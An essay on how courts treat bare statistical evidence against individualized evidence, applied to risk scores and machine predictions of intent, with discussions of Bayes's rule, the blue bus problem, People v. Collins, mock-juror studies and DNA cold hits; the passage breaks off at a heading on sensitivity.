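# Statistical and Individualized Evidence When Courts Weigh Machine Predictions of Intent

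## What are courts asked to believe when a machine predicts intent?

In law, statistical evidence shows how often something happens in a group. Individualized evidence concerns a particular person or event, such as a witness's testimony that she saw the defendant at the door, though lawyers disagree about what counts as individualized. Courts have often been reluctant to decide against someone on a statistic alone, and legal scholars and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this reluctance makes sense.

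That argument now extends to software. Judges, police and parole boards receive predictions of what a person will do, expressed as a number or a grade, and similar methods could yield a number for what a person meant when they acted. *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, a law article about sentencing tools, finds predictive technology at every stage of the American criminal process and notes that public and private bodies outside the justice system build it. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for US judges, points out that some risk tools use machine learning and others do not. The difference matters less here because a table of points and a neural network both use records about other people to turn facts about a person into an estimate, and the dispute is over what a court may do with that estimate.

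### Three claims that sound alike

People speak loosely of machines that "predict intent", and the phrase covers claims of quite different kinds.

A forecast is a claim that a person will do something, such as miss a court date or commit another robbery. An inference about a state of mind concerns what a person wanted or knew when they acted. A group claim places a person in a group whose members mostly have some trait. For example, "Most people who drive a carload of drugs across a border know the drugs are there" is a group claim, and the only fact it uses about a particular driver is that he drove such a car.

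The three claims differ in how they can be checked. One can check a forecast by waiting to see what the person does, unless the court locks the person up, which prevents anyone from finding out. One can check a group claim by counting, if someone can learn the truth about each member. A past state of mind usually leaves no such record. The closest substitutes are a confession or a jury's verdict, and a verdict is itself an inference. A developer who wants to train or test a system that infers intent therefore usually lacks a direct record of the right answers, a problem that the developer of a forecasting tool mostly avoids.

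A claim about couriers as a group can easily turn into "he knew" without anyone noticing, and a forecast of arrest can turn into "he means to do it again". Baker and Hobart suggest that judges ask whether a query to an AI system calls for "a judgment, a fact, or a prediction". They also list, as an open due process question, whether courts should apply algorithms that depend on group data to individuals at all.

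### What a risk score forecasts

A risk score is a number or grade that ranks a person's chance of some future recorded event. Many such scores concern recidivism, or reoffending. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial product that several US states use. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for judges deciding whether to release people before trial, shows why the word "recorded" is important.

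APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the organisation that supports the tool, defines the three outcomes the tool forecasts. A "failure to appear" is a missed pretrial hearing to which the court responds with a warrant or a similar measure. A "new criminal arrest" is any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons, and a "new violent criminal arrest" is any such arrest for a violent offence. The tool uses nine facts, including the person's age at arrest, any pending charge, past convictions, past missed hearings and any past sentence to incarceration. Each fact carries points, and the total converts to a scale from 1 to 6 for missed hearings and for new arrests, and to a flag, present or absent, for violent arrests.

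These outcomes don't record what anyone wants or plans. A person who forgets a hearing and a person who flees the state count the same if the court issues a warrant for both. Arrest outcomes omit crimes that police never trace to anyone and include arrests of people who did nothing. They also depend on where police look. Baker and Hobart quote a summary of decades of research finding that police are more likely to arrest African-American and Latinx people than white people for the same conduct. A forecast of arrest is therefore partly a forecast of what police will do. A prosecutor who tells a judge that a high score shows a defendant "intends" to reoffend is adding a claim about intent that is not part of the score.

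### Intent as the criminal law means it

Mens rea is the mental state, such as intent or knowledge, that a crime requires. *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, a survey by the philosopher Ross of the debate over statistical proof, treats the act and the mental state as separate claims, and the prosecution has to prove both.

American law commonly grades mental states. A person acts purposely when they aim to bring about a result, and knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing or practically certain of what will follow. They are reckless when they see a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligent when they fail to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) covers the same levels and adds wilful blindness, in which a person avoids learning a fact because they think it is probably true and expect more trouble if they know it.

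These grades often decide which crime a person has committed and how long the sentence will be. The driver with drugs in the door panels may have known about them, may have suspected and avoided looking, or may have had no idea. A jury can do little with an output that reads "intent: 80 percent" until someone explains which of these mental states it refers to.

### How sure a court has to be

The standard of proof is how strongly a party must establish a fact. Police and parole boards work under looser tests that lawyers do not always call standards of proof. In the United States, the main ones are roughly as follows.

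| Stage | What a machine's output might concern | What the decision-maker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Police stop | Whether this person is up to something | Reasonable suspicion: specific facts that point to the individual, more than a hunch |
| Arrest or search | Whether an offence has taken place and who did it | Probable cause: trustworthy facts that would persuade a prudent person |
| Bail | Missed hearings or arrests before trial | Largely the judge's discretion; federal law demands clear and convincing evidence before a judge detains someone as dangerous |
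| Criminal trial | A past act and the state of mind behind it | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of every element |
| Civil trial | Who caused a harm, sometimes with what intent | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not); often clear and convincing evidence for fraud |
| Sentence | The chance of reoffending | The judge's discretion within legal limits; disputed facts usually need a preponderance |
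| Parole | The chance of reoffending after release | The board's discretion, often with no fixed degree of proof |
| Civil commitment | Mental illness and future danger | Clear and convincing evidence |

Courts mostly use forecasts where the standard of proof is lower. The standard is highest at a criminal trial, but the question there is about the past, so a forecast is irrelevant.

Civil commitment, the confinement of a person in a psychiatric hospital against their will, is difficult because a court must apply a formal standard of proof to a forecast. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Frank Addington's mother had petitioned to have him committed indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but disputed the opinion of two psychiatrists that he was probably dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof conveys to the factfinder the "degree of confidence our society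 thinks he should have" and divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. In a dispute over money, the sides share that risk about equally. Someone facing indefinite confinement has much more to lose than the state does, so the Court held that proof by a preponderance of the evidence was not enough.

The Court also held that the Constitution did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. It reasoned partly that commitment is not punishment and that doctors and family would have chances to correct a mistake later. It also reasoned that the criminal standard works because it applies to "specific, knowable facts", whereas danger is a matter of expert interpretation, and it saw a "serious question" whether a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous. This last argument is uncomfortable because it lowers the standard of proof on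 the ground that the evidence might be too weak to meet a higher one. Anyone offering a machine's forecast to a court could try to make the same argument.

The standard of proof varies even within commitment cases. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the lower standard of a preponderance of the evidence for committing a defendant acquitted by reason of insanity. It reasoned that such an acquittal supports an inference of continuing mental illness and lowers the risk of confining someone who is only eccentric.

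### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a tool that is good in the ordinary sense is used to screen a large population in which 2 percent of people plan to commit an offence. It flags 90 percent of those who have a plan and 5 percent of those who do not. These figures are invented. How likely is it that a flagged person has a plan?

About 27 percent of the people the tool flags have a plan, though many people would guess something near 90 percent. Of 10,000 people, 200 have a plan, and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 who have none. That makes 670 flagged people, of whom 180 have a plan.

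The 2 percent is the base rate, meaning how common a trait is in a group before anyone knows more about a particular member. The general method for combining it with new evidence is Bayes's rule, which Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the same judges' manual, put in terms of odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, here 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive result on a yes-or-no test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 18 to 49, which is a probability of 18 / (18 + 49), again about 0.27.

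A likelihood ratio of 18 is respectable evidence, enough to raise the probability that a person has a plan from 2 percent to 27 percent. It does not mean that the person is 18 times more likely to have a plan than not to have one. The two statements sound similar in court, and Kaye and Stern refer readers to cases in which they were confused. In their illustration, blood from a crime scene and the defendant's blood are both type A, which 42 percent of people have, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. The match raises the probability that the blood is the defendant's to 70 percent if the odds were even beforehand, but only to 19 percent if they were 1 to 10.

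Ross describes a natural though contested reading on which a preponderance means a probability above 0.5 and the criminal standard means something in the region of 0.9 or more. On that reading, a 27 percent probability that a flagged person has a plan meets neither standard. With the same tool, the base rate would have to pass about 5 percent before a flagged person was more likely than not to have a plan, and it would have to reach one in three for that probability to be 90 percent. If the base rate stayed at 2 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent for the probability to reach 90 percent.

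The base rate must also fit the person in question. Two percent is a fair starting point for someone the screen picked out of the whole population. If police ran the check because a friend had reported a threat, the friend's report raises the starting odds, and the flag still multiplies them by 18.

### Calibration and the AUC

A single figure for "accuracy" can mislead. The same invented tool gets 9,490 of the 10,000 people right, or 94.9 percent, but a tool that flagged nobody would get 98 percent right.

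Researchers therefore tend to report other measures. The most common for risk scores is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The invented tool has an AUC of 0.925, which is very high, but most of the people it flags have no plan. This is possible because the AUC measures ranking and does not take the base rate into account.

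A tool is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for its other stated probabilities. If the tool reported "27 percent" for each flagged person, it would be well calibrated for this population. In a population where 20 percent of people have a plan, about 82 percent of those flagged would have one, so the reported 27 percent would be badly wrong even though the AUC had not changed. A grade such as the PSA's 1 to 6 can be read as a probability only after somebody counts how often people with each grade had the outcome, in a population like the one at hand.

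A low base rate pushes any tool towards false alarms. The Baker Institute's *Predicting Arrests, but Little Else* reports a similar imbalance in recidivism tools, most of which identify low-risk people fairly well but are more prone to put a low-risk person in a moderate or high band.

### A statistic and a witness

Machine predictions may pose a problem for courts even when the probabilities are high enough, so a better tool or a higher base rate might not solve it. In the blue bus case, a stock example in this debate, the only evidence against a bus company is that it runs 75 percent of the buses on the route where a bus injured a pedestrian. This is bare statistical evidence, meaning it gives only the frequency of something in a group to which the person, or here the bus, belongs.

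On another route, where blue and red buses are equally common, a witness says that the bus was blue. Tests in the same light show that she names the colour correctly 75 percent of the time, whichever colour it is, so her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. By Bayes's rule, even odds become 3 to 1, and the probability that the bus was blue is 75 percent.

Most lawyers would let a jury find against the company on the witness's word if the jury believed her. According to Ross, the common view is that a verdict based on the company's share of the buses would be improper. But Ross also notes that a witness's reliability can be expressed as a frequency, by comparing her with other people who testify, and that the literature has no clear account of what makes evidence statistical. The probability is 75 percent in both cases, so anyone who accepts the witness but rejects the share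 of the buses needs some other reason for treating them differently.

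## Why do courts hesitate to decide a case on a bare statistic?

The blue bus case is based on a real accident. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver named Smith off the road and into a parked car. She sued the Rapid Transit company but had little evidence that the bus belonged to it. According to Quimbee's *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc*, a summary for law students, Rapid Transit held the only public franchise for a bus line on that street. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company instead of leaving the decision to the jury, and in 1945 the state's highest court agreed.

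The court gave two reasons for ruling against Smith. The first was that a franchise does not keep private or chartered buses off a street, so the bus could easily have belonged to someone else. The second, broader reason was that a plaintiff needs more than odds that mathematically favour her. Casebriefs' *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc*, another student summary, gives the resulting rule that the judge or jury must believe the claim is true. The first reason implies only that Smith's evidence was too weak, but many later writers have read the case as resting on the second, in which case she might have lost even with better numbers.

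Nobody in the Smith case offered a statistic. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, supplied one in "Trial by Mathematics" (1971), an article that warned against mathematical methods in trials. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) restates his example, in which everyone accepts that a blue bus negligently ran the plaintiff down, and the Blue Bus Company operates 80 percent of the blue buses in town. The plaintiff has no number plate or other evidence of who owned the bus. Later writers often drop the colour and use the company's share of all the buses on a route.

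In what philosophers call the proof paradox, a bare statistic can make a claim probable enough to meet the standard of proof and still seem unfit to support a verdict. If a statistic makes a claim against a company 80 percent probable, that seems well above what a civil claim needs. A court that rules for the company accepts the less probable account, and over many such cases it would be wrong four times in five.

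If every injured pedestrian brought the same evidence, the Blue Bus Company would lose every case. It would pay for the accidents its own buses caused and for the fifth caused by its competitors, who would pay nothing. Even if its drivers became the most careful in town, the result would be the same.

### The gatecrasher and the prisoners

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers sue one spectator. They issued no tickets, so he cannot produce a stub, and nobody saw him pay or climb the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, which is just more likely than not. Cohen pointed out that the organisers could bring the same case against every spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees while admitting that 499 people had already paid.

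If the court holds all 1,000 attendees liable, it wrongs the 499 who paid, and if it holds nobody liable, it lets off the 501 who didn't. The first policy makes two fewer mistakes, which is a weak reason to make 499 people pay twice. But the narrow margin can't be the whole problem. Ross (2021), in *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, uses a version in which only 300 people paid, so the probability that a given attendee didn't pay rises to 70 percent, and reports that the usual intuition is still against the organisers.

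Charles Nesson, another Harvard law professor, turned the puzzle into a criminal case in 1979. Twenty-four of 25 prisoners attack a guard together, while the other runs and hides. In the version in *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, an unsigned draft paper, a camera records the attack, but the picture is too grainy to tell apart men in identical jumpsuits. Prosecutors pick one prisoner at random and charge him with murder. The probability that he took part is 96 percent. Other writers have 99 of 100 prisoners attack. Either probability exceeds the roughly 90 percent that some people take "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean. If prosecutors charged all 25 and the jury reasoned the same way about each, it would convict them all, even though everyone in the courtroom would know that one was innocent.

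David Kaye suggested that a juror's degree of belief need not match the statistical frequency. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) replies that this only restates the puzzle, because people's unwillingness to accept a highly probable claim is what needs explaining. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, treats the unwillingness as a mistake and argues that statistical evidence alone should be enough for a civil ruling and even for a criminal conviction. Most philosophers who discuss the cases look instead for something the statistic lacks, such as a causal link to the event.

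### Is it really 80 percent?

*Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* questions whether the statistic supports the probability drawn from it. Going from "80 of the 100 buses are blue" to "the bus was probably blue" requires assuming that every bus was equally likely to have crashed. The paper compares this to a case where a library book is covered in scribbles and the two suspects are Annie, who owns 80 pens, and Bob, who owns 20. Nobody would say that Annie is 80 percent likely to have done it, because a person decides to scribble before picking up a pen. Similarly, if a crash results from a company's earlier decision, such as running buses with bad brakes, the size of its fleet may tell us little about which company made that decision.

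The paper works through an example. One of the two companies, and only one, has a reckless policy that gives each of its buses a 5 percent chance of crashing. We don't know which company, so we start with even odds. Then exactly one bus crashes. The probability of exactly one crash is:

if the policy is Blue's: 80 × 0.05 × 0.95^79 ≈ 0.07

if the policy is Red's: 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.38

The probability that the bus was blue is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.38), or about 16 percent, because a reckless company with 80 buses would probably have had more than one crash. If the policy creates a 1 percent risk per bus instead, the probability is just under 70 percent.

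This is a good reason for caution in a real lawsuit, where nobody is likely to know how risk varies between two fleets. But the puzzle remains if we assume that the two companies are equally careful and their buses cover equal distances, because the 80 percent figure is then correct. The objection also doesn't apply to the prisoner example, as the paper accepts, because that number comes from a count of who took part.

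### One chance in twelve million

A share of buses is at least something that a person can count. In *People v. Collins*, the prosecutor made the numbers up.

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with fair hair running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who fitted the description and owned a yellow Lincoln. The identifications were weak, because Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm, and Bass had been unsure about Malcolm at a police lineup.

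The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college to explain the product rule, which multiplies the probabilities of independent events to give the probability that they all occur. The instructor said he could not put a probability on a car being yellow, so the prosecutor proposed figures for him to assume.

| Characteristic | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
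| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor told the jury that the figures were conservative and that the real chance was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants. Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968).

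The court first objected that the prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six figures. It doubted that anyone could collect such evidence, because nobody can say which people and cars might have been near that alley. The prosecution also hadn't shown that the characteristics were independent, and some plainly weren't, since men with beards usually have moustaches. If all of them did, 1 man in 10 would have both instead of 1 in 40, and that correction alone would change 1 in 12 million to 1 in 3 million.

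The third mistake would have remained even with perfect data. The prosecutor invited the jury to treat 1 in 12 million as the chance that the defendants were innocent. The figure was an estimate of how rarely a random couple fits the description, but the jury needed to know how likely a couple who fit it was to be innocent. Thompson and Schumann (1987) call this confusion the "prosecutor's fallacy" in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. In one of their experiments, undergraduates made more errors in the prosecution's favour when they were given the rarity of a matching trait as a conditional probability than when they were given it as a percentage.

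Bayes's rule shows the size of the mistake. Suppose that 12 million couples could have committed the robbery, each with equal probability. The prior odds against the Collinses are then about 12 million to 1. The match multiplies their odds of guilt by 12 million, which brings the probability that they are guilty to about 50 percent before the jury considers any other evidence.

The court made a related calculation in an appendix. Let p be the frequency of the description and N the number of couples. The probability that at least two couples fit, given that at least one does, is

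[1 − (1 − p)^N − N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With p at 1 in 12 million and N at 12 million, this is about 0.264 / 0.632, or 42 percent. The court concluded from the prosecutor's own figures that there was more than a 40 percent chance that the area contained another such couple. That conclusion depends on a very large pool, since the same formula gives only about 12 percent with 3 million couples. The court admitted that nobody could determine N, which was another reason to distrust the exercise.

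The *Collins* court called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and worried that jurors would give a number too much weight compared with risks they could not quantify, such as a mistaken witness or a false beard. It also saw no inherent conflict between mathematics and law. The prosecution had evidence besides the calculation, including Bass's identification and $35 in traffic fines that Malcolm paid the day after the robbery, close to the amount in the stolen purse. *Collins* is therefore poor evidence that courts reject sound statistics, though writers on the proof paradox often cite it.

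### What mock jurors do

In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells tested how people judge the blue bus problem. Tripp's undergraduate thesis, *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (2010), describes the design. Participants read about Mrs Prob, a colour-blind woman whose dog was killed by a bus on a road used only by the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company. Some participants read that Blue's buses made up 80 percent of the traffic. Others read that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that 80 percent of his log entries were correct. Everyone then estimated the probability that the Blue Bus Company was responsible and gave a verdict.

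Both groups put the probability at about 80 percent, but participants who read about the attendant were much more likely to find the company liable. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, named this the Wells effect and ran three experiments to explain it. Wells had proposed that jurors want evidence whose truth depends on the facts in dispute. If the bus was grey, the attendant's entry is wrong, but the traffic figure is correct whichever bus hit the dog. According to Tripp, the later experiments counted against this idea. They also counted against the idea that people simply trust other people, because participants accepted a computer program's finding as readily as a human witness's.

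Those experiments most consistently supported ease of simulation, the idea that jurors are reluctant to find a defendant liable when they can easily imagine how the defendant might not have done it. But when the researchers directly measured how easily jurors could imagine this, it accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts.

Tripp's own experiment replicated the effect. Some participants read that tyre tracks on the dog matched 80 percent of Blue's ten buses and 20 percent of Grey's ten, while others again read about a weigh attendant who was right 80 percent of the time. Further versions used 40 percent instead of 80. Overall, 44 percent of those who read about the attendant found the company liable, against 24 percent of those who read about the tracks. In the 80 percent versions, those who read about the tracks gave a higher average probability than those who read about the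 attendant (77 percent against 69 percent) but found the company liable less often.

The tracks and the attendant have the same likelihood ratio, 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which turns even odds into 80 percent. The tracks came from the bus that killed the dog, so they are not bare statistical evidence, and the reluctance may therefore extend beyond group frequencies. Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) came to a similar view in *Seeing is Believing*. In four experiments, people remained reluctant to impose liability on indirect evidence even when the researchers controlled for its statistical nature and for the probability that people assigned to it. Zamir and colleagues called this an "anti-inference bias", and *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* reports seven further experiments on it.

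Some of the reluctance may be confusion about the standard of proof. In Tripp's study, 38 of the initial 152 students failed a quiz on the meaning of "preponderance of the evidence" immediately after reading the definition. Further exclusions left only 92 students across eight combinations of conditions, so the finer comparisons are weak. McKinlay's *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (2017) tested whether stating the standard as 51 percent helps. The 67 participants were law students, and the evidence made liability 70, 51 or 50.01 percent probable. According to the paper's subtitle, probabilistic evidence "still defies correct liability assignment".

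The effect has held up, but its cause remains unsettled. Most of these participants read a short summary without lawyers or other jurors present. Their task also differed from that of the judge in *Smith*, who had to decide whether the case should go to a jury.

### Do American courts have a rule against it?

Allen and Smiciklas (2022) dispute the common assumption in the literature that the law shares the mock jurors' reluctance. In *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, they argue that judges in the United States admit even bare statistics, and let verdicts rest on them, when the evidence is reliable. On their reading, *Smith* is a minor case about poor evidence. They add that the relevant group was anything on the road that looked like a bus, not just commercial buses.

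Courts have accepted probabilistic evidence in many decisions. The court that decided *Smith* held in 2014 that a fingerprint match, which it described as "necessarily probabilistic", was enough for a jury to identify the culprit beyond reasonable doubt. In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer that a defendant's heroin was smuggled because most heroin in the country was. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), it let an expert testify about what most drug couriers know. Allen and Smiciklas searched for judicial statements that "mere probability is insufficient" and found no case that treated probability as generally suspect.

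The mail fraud cases are especially useful because the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the fraud involved the mail or a commercial carrier, and often nobody remembers posting a particular letter. Federal appeals courts have upheld convictions on testimony about how an office normally sent its letters. In one case, the witness conceded that staff might not always have followed the practice. These convictions rely on an inference from what an office usually did to what it did with one letter. That inference is easy to accept because the defendant's guilt rarely depends on any real doubt about whether the letter was mailed.

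Allen and Smiciklas are less convincing about cases that went the other way. In *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber* (1969), one manufacturer had supplied 75 to 80 percent of a shop's tyres, and a federal appeals court refused to let a jury infer from that share that it had made the tyre that exploded. Allen and Smiciklas treat this as another case of bad evidence, but the share was above one half and more precise than anything in *Smith*.

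In *Stephens v. State* (1989), Wyoming's highest court reversed a conviction for child sexual abuse after the jury had heard that relatives commit 80 to 85 percent of such abuse. Allen and Smiciklas point out that the same court accepted DNA statistics in a 1993 decision. But a court can accept DNA statistics, which show how rare a profile is, and still reject statistics on the share of such crimes committed by people in the defendant's position.

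In another well-known case, Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin on several trips, and at sentencing the trial judge estimated the amount on the earlier trips partly from what other smugglers had carried. A federal appeals court twice rejected the estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi. Allen and Smiciklas reply that the court was interpreting the federal sentencing guidelines, and that it later treated its remarks about specific evidence as not binding. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the judges read the guidelines that way.

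Allen and Smiciklas's test requires a party who offers a probability to show how they arrived at it, why it is probative and "how it maps onto the case at hand". A judge who thinks that a company's share of the buses is not evidence about this bus could reject the probability under the last requirement and describe the problem as one of reliability. Allen and Smiciklas have shown that American law has no general rule against statistics, but not that judges treat a group frequency like any other evidence.

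### Trucks, pills and protective clothing

Courts have sometimes accepted a group figure in civil cases. Ross cites *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1979) as a real analogue of the blue bus case. Ice flew off a yellow truck with the Hertz name on it and injured people in another vehicle. Hertz owned 90 percent of the trucks that carried its name, and its licensees owned the rest. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that this was enough for the case to go forward. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* describes a similar case about a defective aircraft bolt, *Kramer v. Weedhopper*, in which a 90 percent share of the supply was enough for the claim against the larger supplier to go forward.

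A handful of cases can't establish that 90 percent is enough and 80 percent is not, and the preponderance standard requires neither percentage. The parties' access to evidence may matter as much as the statistic. Hertz was in a better position than the injured people to find out where its trucks had been. Courts have less sympathy for plaintiffs who have not looked hard for evidence. A federal appeals court wrote in 2003 that judges need not spend effort on a case until the plaintiff has made a sufficient search.

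In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court went further in the plaintiff's favour without accepting the statistic as proof of who did it. Judith Sindell said she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify the one that made her mother's pills. The court ruled that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the market, each would have to pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

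A company with 20 percent of the market would pay 20 percent of each such award, and over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. If a court treated the blue buses this way, the Blue Bus Company would pay 80 percent of each pedestrian's damages instead of all of them, and the court would not have to declare that a blue bus was responsible. *Sindell* gives Allen and Smiciklas little support, because the judges would not have needed to change what the plaintiff had to prove if a large market share already proved that a company had caused the injury.

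In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant sued for unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which Tyson had not recorded. An expert studied 744 videotaped observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and 21.25 in another. The jury used this evidence to award about $2.9 million, even though it credited fast and slow workers in the same department with the same time.

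The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award and refused to adopt a general rule for or against statistical proof in class actions. It reasoned that each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual suit. An earlier decision had allowed workers to prove their hours by reasonable inference when an employer failed to keep proper records. The Court therefore accepted an average as proof about individuals partly because the defendant was to blame for the lack of better evidence.

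### DNA and very large numbers

Ross extends the blue bus puzzle by adding more statistics. Suppose that the Blue Bus Company runs 75 percent of the buses on the route, and that the bus that hit the pedestrian left marks from a brand of tyre found on 90 percent of Blue's buses and 5 percent of its rival's. Police also find a hubcap of a type fitted to 96 percent of Blue's buses and 2 percent of its rival's. If the tyres and hubcaps are independent, the odds that the bus was blue are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. Each piece of evidence is a frequency, but few people would still want to deny the pedestrian compensation.

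A single DNA match can produce much longer odds. In a "cold hit", police have no suspect until they search a database and find someone whose profile matches a sample from the crime. Ross notes that courts and legal scholars have been more willing than philosophers to accept convictions on such evidence alone. In *Derr* (2013), a rape case in which a database search had led police to the defendant, Maryland's highest court held that jurors could rationally convict on the DNA testimony. Courts in Tennessee and Arkansas have also held that DNA alone can identify the culprit, and the Irish Supreme Court upheld such a conviction in 2017.

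The mistake in *Collins* is easy to repeat with DNA evidence. In Ross's own example, a forensic scientist puts "the chance of the DNA not belonging to that person" at 1 in 10 million. Laboratories normally estimate the chance that an unrelated person would match, which is a different figure. If 5 million people could have committed the crime and there is no other evidence, a match with a frequency of 1 in 10 million gives odds of only about 2 to 1, or 67 percent. With a frequency of 1 in 10 billion, the odds are about 2,000 to 1, though relatives and laboratory errors then become the larger worry. In *R v Lashley* (2000), the English Court of Appeal quashed a robbery conviction that rested on DNA from a cigarette end at the scene. Perhaps seven to ten men in the United Kingdom shared the profile, and nothing else connected Lashley to the robbery.

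Even a match that leaves no doubt about the source may not show what happened. Allen and Smiciklas describe a 2010 North Carolina case in which police found a drop of a murdered woman's blood on the shoe of a man she had recently left. The court held that the evidence was not enough to convict him. The couple had lived together for a long time, and nobody could show when or how the blood got on the shoe.

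## What might individualized evidence show that a statistic cannot?

In one lawsuit, a pedestrian hit by a bus can show only that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses on the route. In a second, blue and red buses are equally common, and the pedestrian has only a witness who says the bus was blue and who identifies either colour correctly 80 percent of the time. The probability that the bus was blue is 80 percent in both lawsuits, so if the pedestrian should win only the second, the witness must give the court something besides probability.

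Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what individualized evidence might show that a statistic cannot. A good answer has to be consistent with the fact that courts sometimes convict on a DNA match, whose strength is measured by a frequency, and that they do nothing wrong when they believe a credible witness who later turns out to have lied.

### A causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that people find a bare statistic lacking because it has no causal connection with the event. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road in a town where six in ten taxis belong to Red Cab. If a bystander says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked red to him. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its taxis was weaving across the road.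 On this account, the bystander's report and the party are individualized evidence, but the six-in-ten figure is not, because it neither helps to explain the accident nor results from it.

The same reasoning supports the pedestrian's case only in the second lawsuit. A blue bus would explain why the witness reported one, but the company's share of the route has no causal role in what happened.

Numerical evidence can be individualized. Thomson counted hiring statistics as individualized evidence in a discrimination suit, because an employer's intention to discriminate would explain both the makeup of its workforce and its refusal to hire the plaintiff.

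Bare statistics can cause discomfort even when the defendant is blameworthy. In another of Thomson's examples, two men who hate the same person independently shoot at him. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. There is a 95 percent chance that the pellet was Tice's, and Tice certainly tried to kill, yet Thomson expected readers to be uneasy about convicting him of murder.

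Thomson explained why a causal connection should matter to a court by comparing a verdict to a claim to know something. Suppose Alfred knows only that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred can be 95 percent sure that Bert will lose, but if he tells Bert "I know you will lose" and Bert throws the tickets away, Alfred has wronged him, even if Bert does lose. Being right would be "just luck" for Alfred. To say "I know", he needs something that guarantees the result, such as inside information that the draw is rigged. The more Bert stands to lose from a mistake, the surer Alfred must be that he has a guarantee. Jurors impose a penalty when they declare a defendant guilty, so they must be very sure that they have one.

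Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* offers a counterexample. Hannah climbs the fence at a rodeo, and people in the ticket queue see her and do the same. Of the 1,000 spectators, only 300 pay. The organisers pick Hannah at random and sue her based on that count. Her climb caused the statistic, but the evidence against her is no better than the evidence against anyone else in the stands.

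Thomson's discussion of another point suggests an answer. Mrs Smith saw a taxi coming at her. The taxi may have been red, but her report is not evidence that it was red unless there is some reason to think its being red affected what she saw. Similarly, a court with no reason to think Hannah went first has no reason to connect the count with her.

Blome-Tillmann also objected that if a bus was not blue, its being blue cannot have caused a witness to report a blue bus, so evidence that misleads a court would never be individualized. But Thomson only asked speakers to be "more or less sure" that they have a guarantee, and a careful jury can be sure and still be wrong. On that reading, the test is whether the jury has good reason to believe the causal connection exists. DNA evidence then fits the account well, because the match would be explained by the defendant having left the blood.

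### Sensitivity

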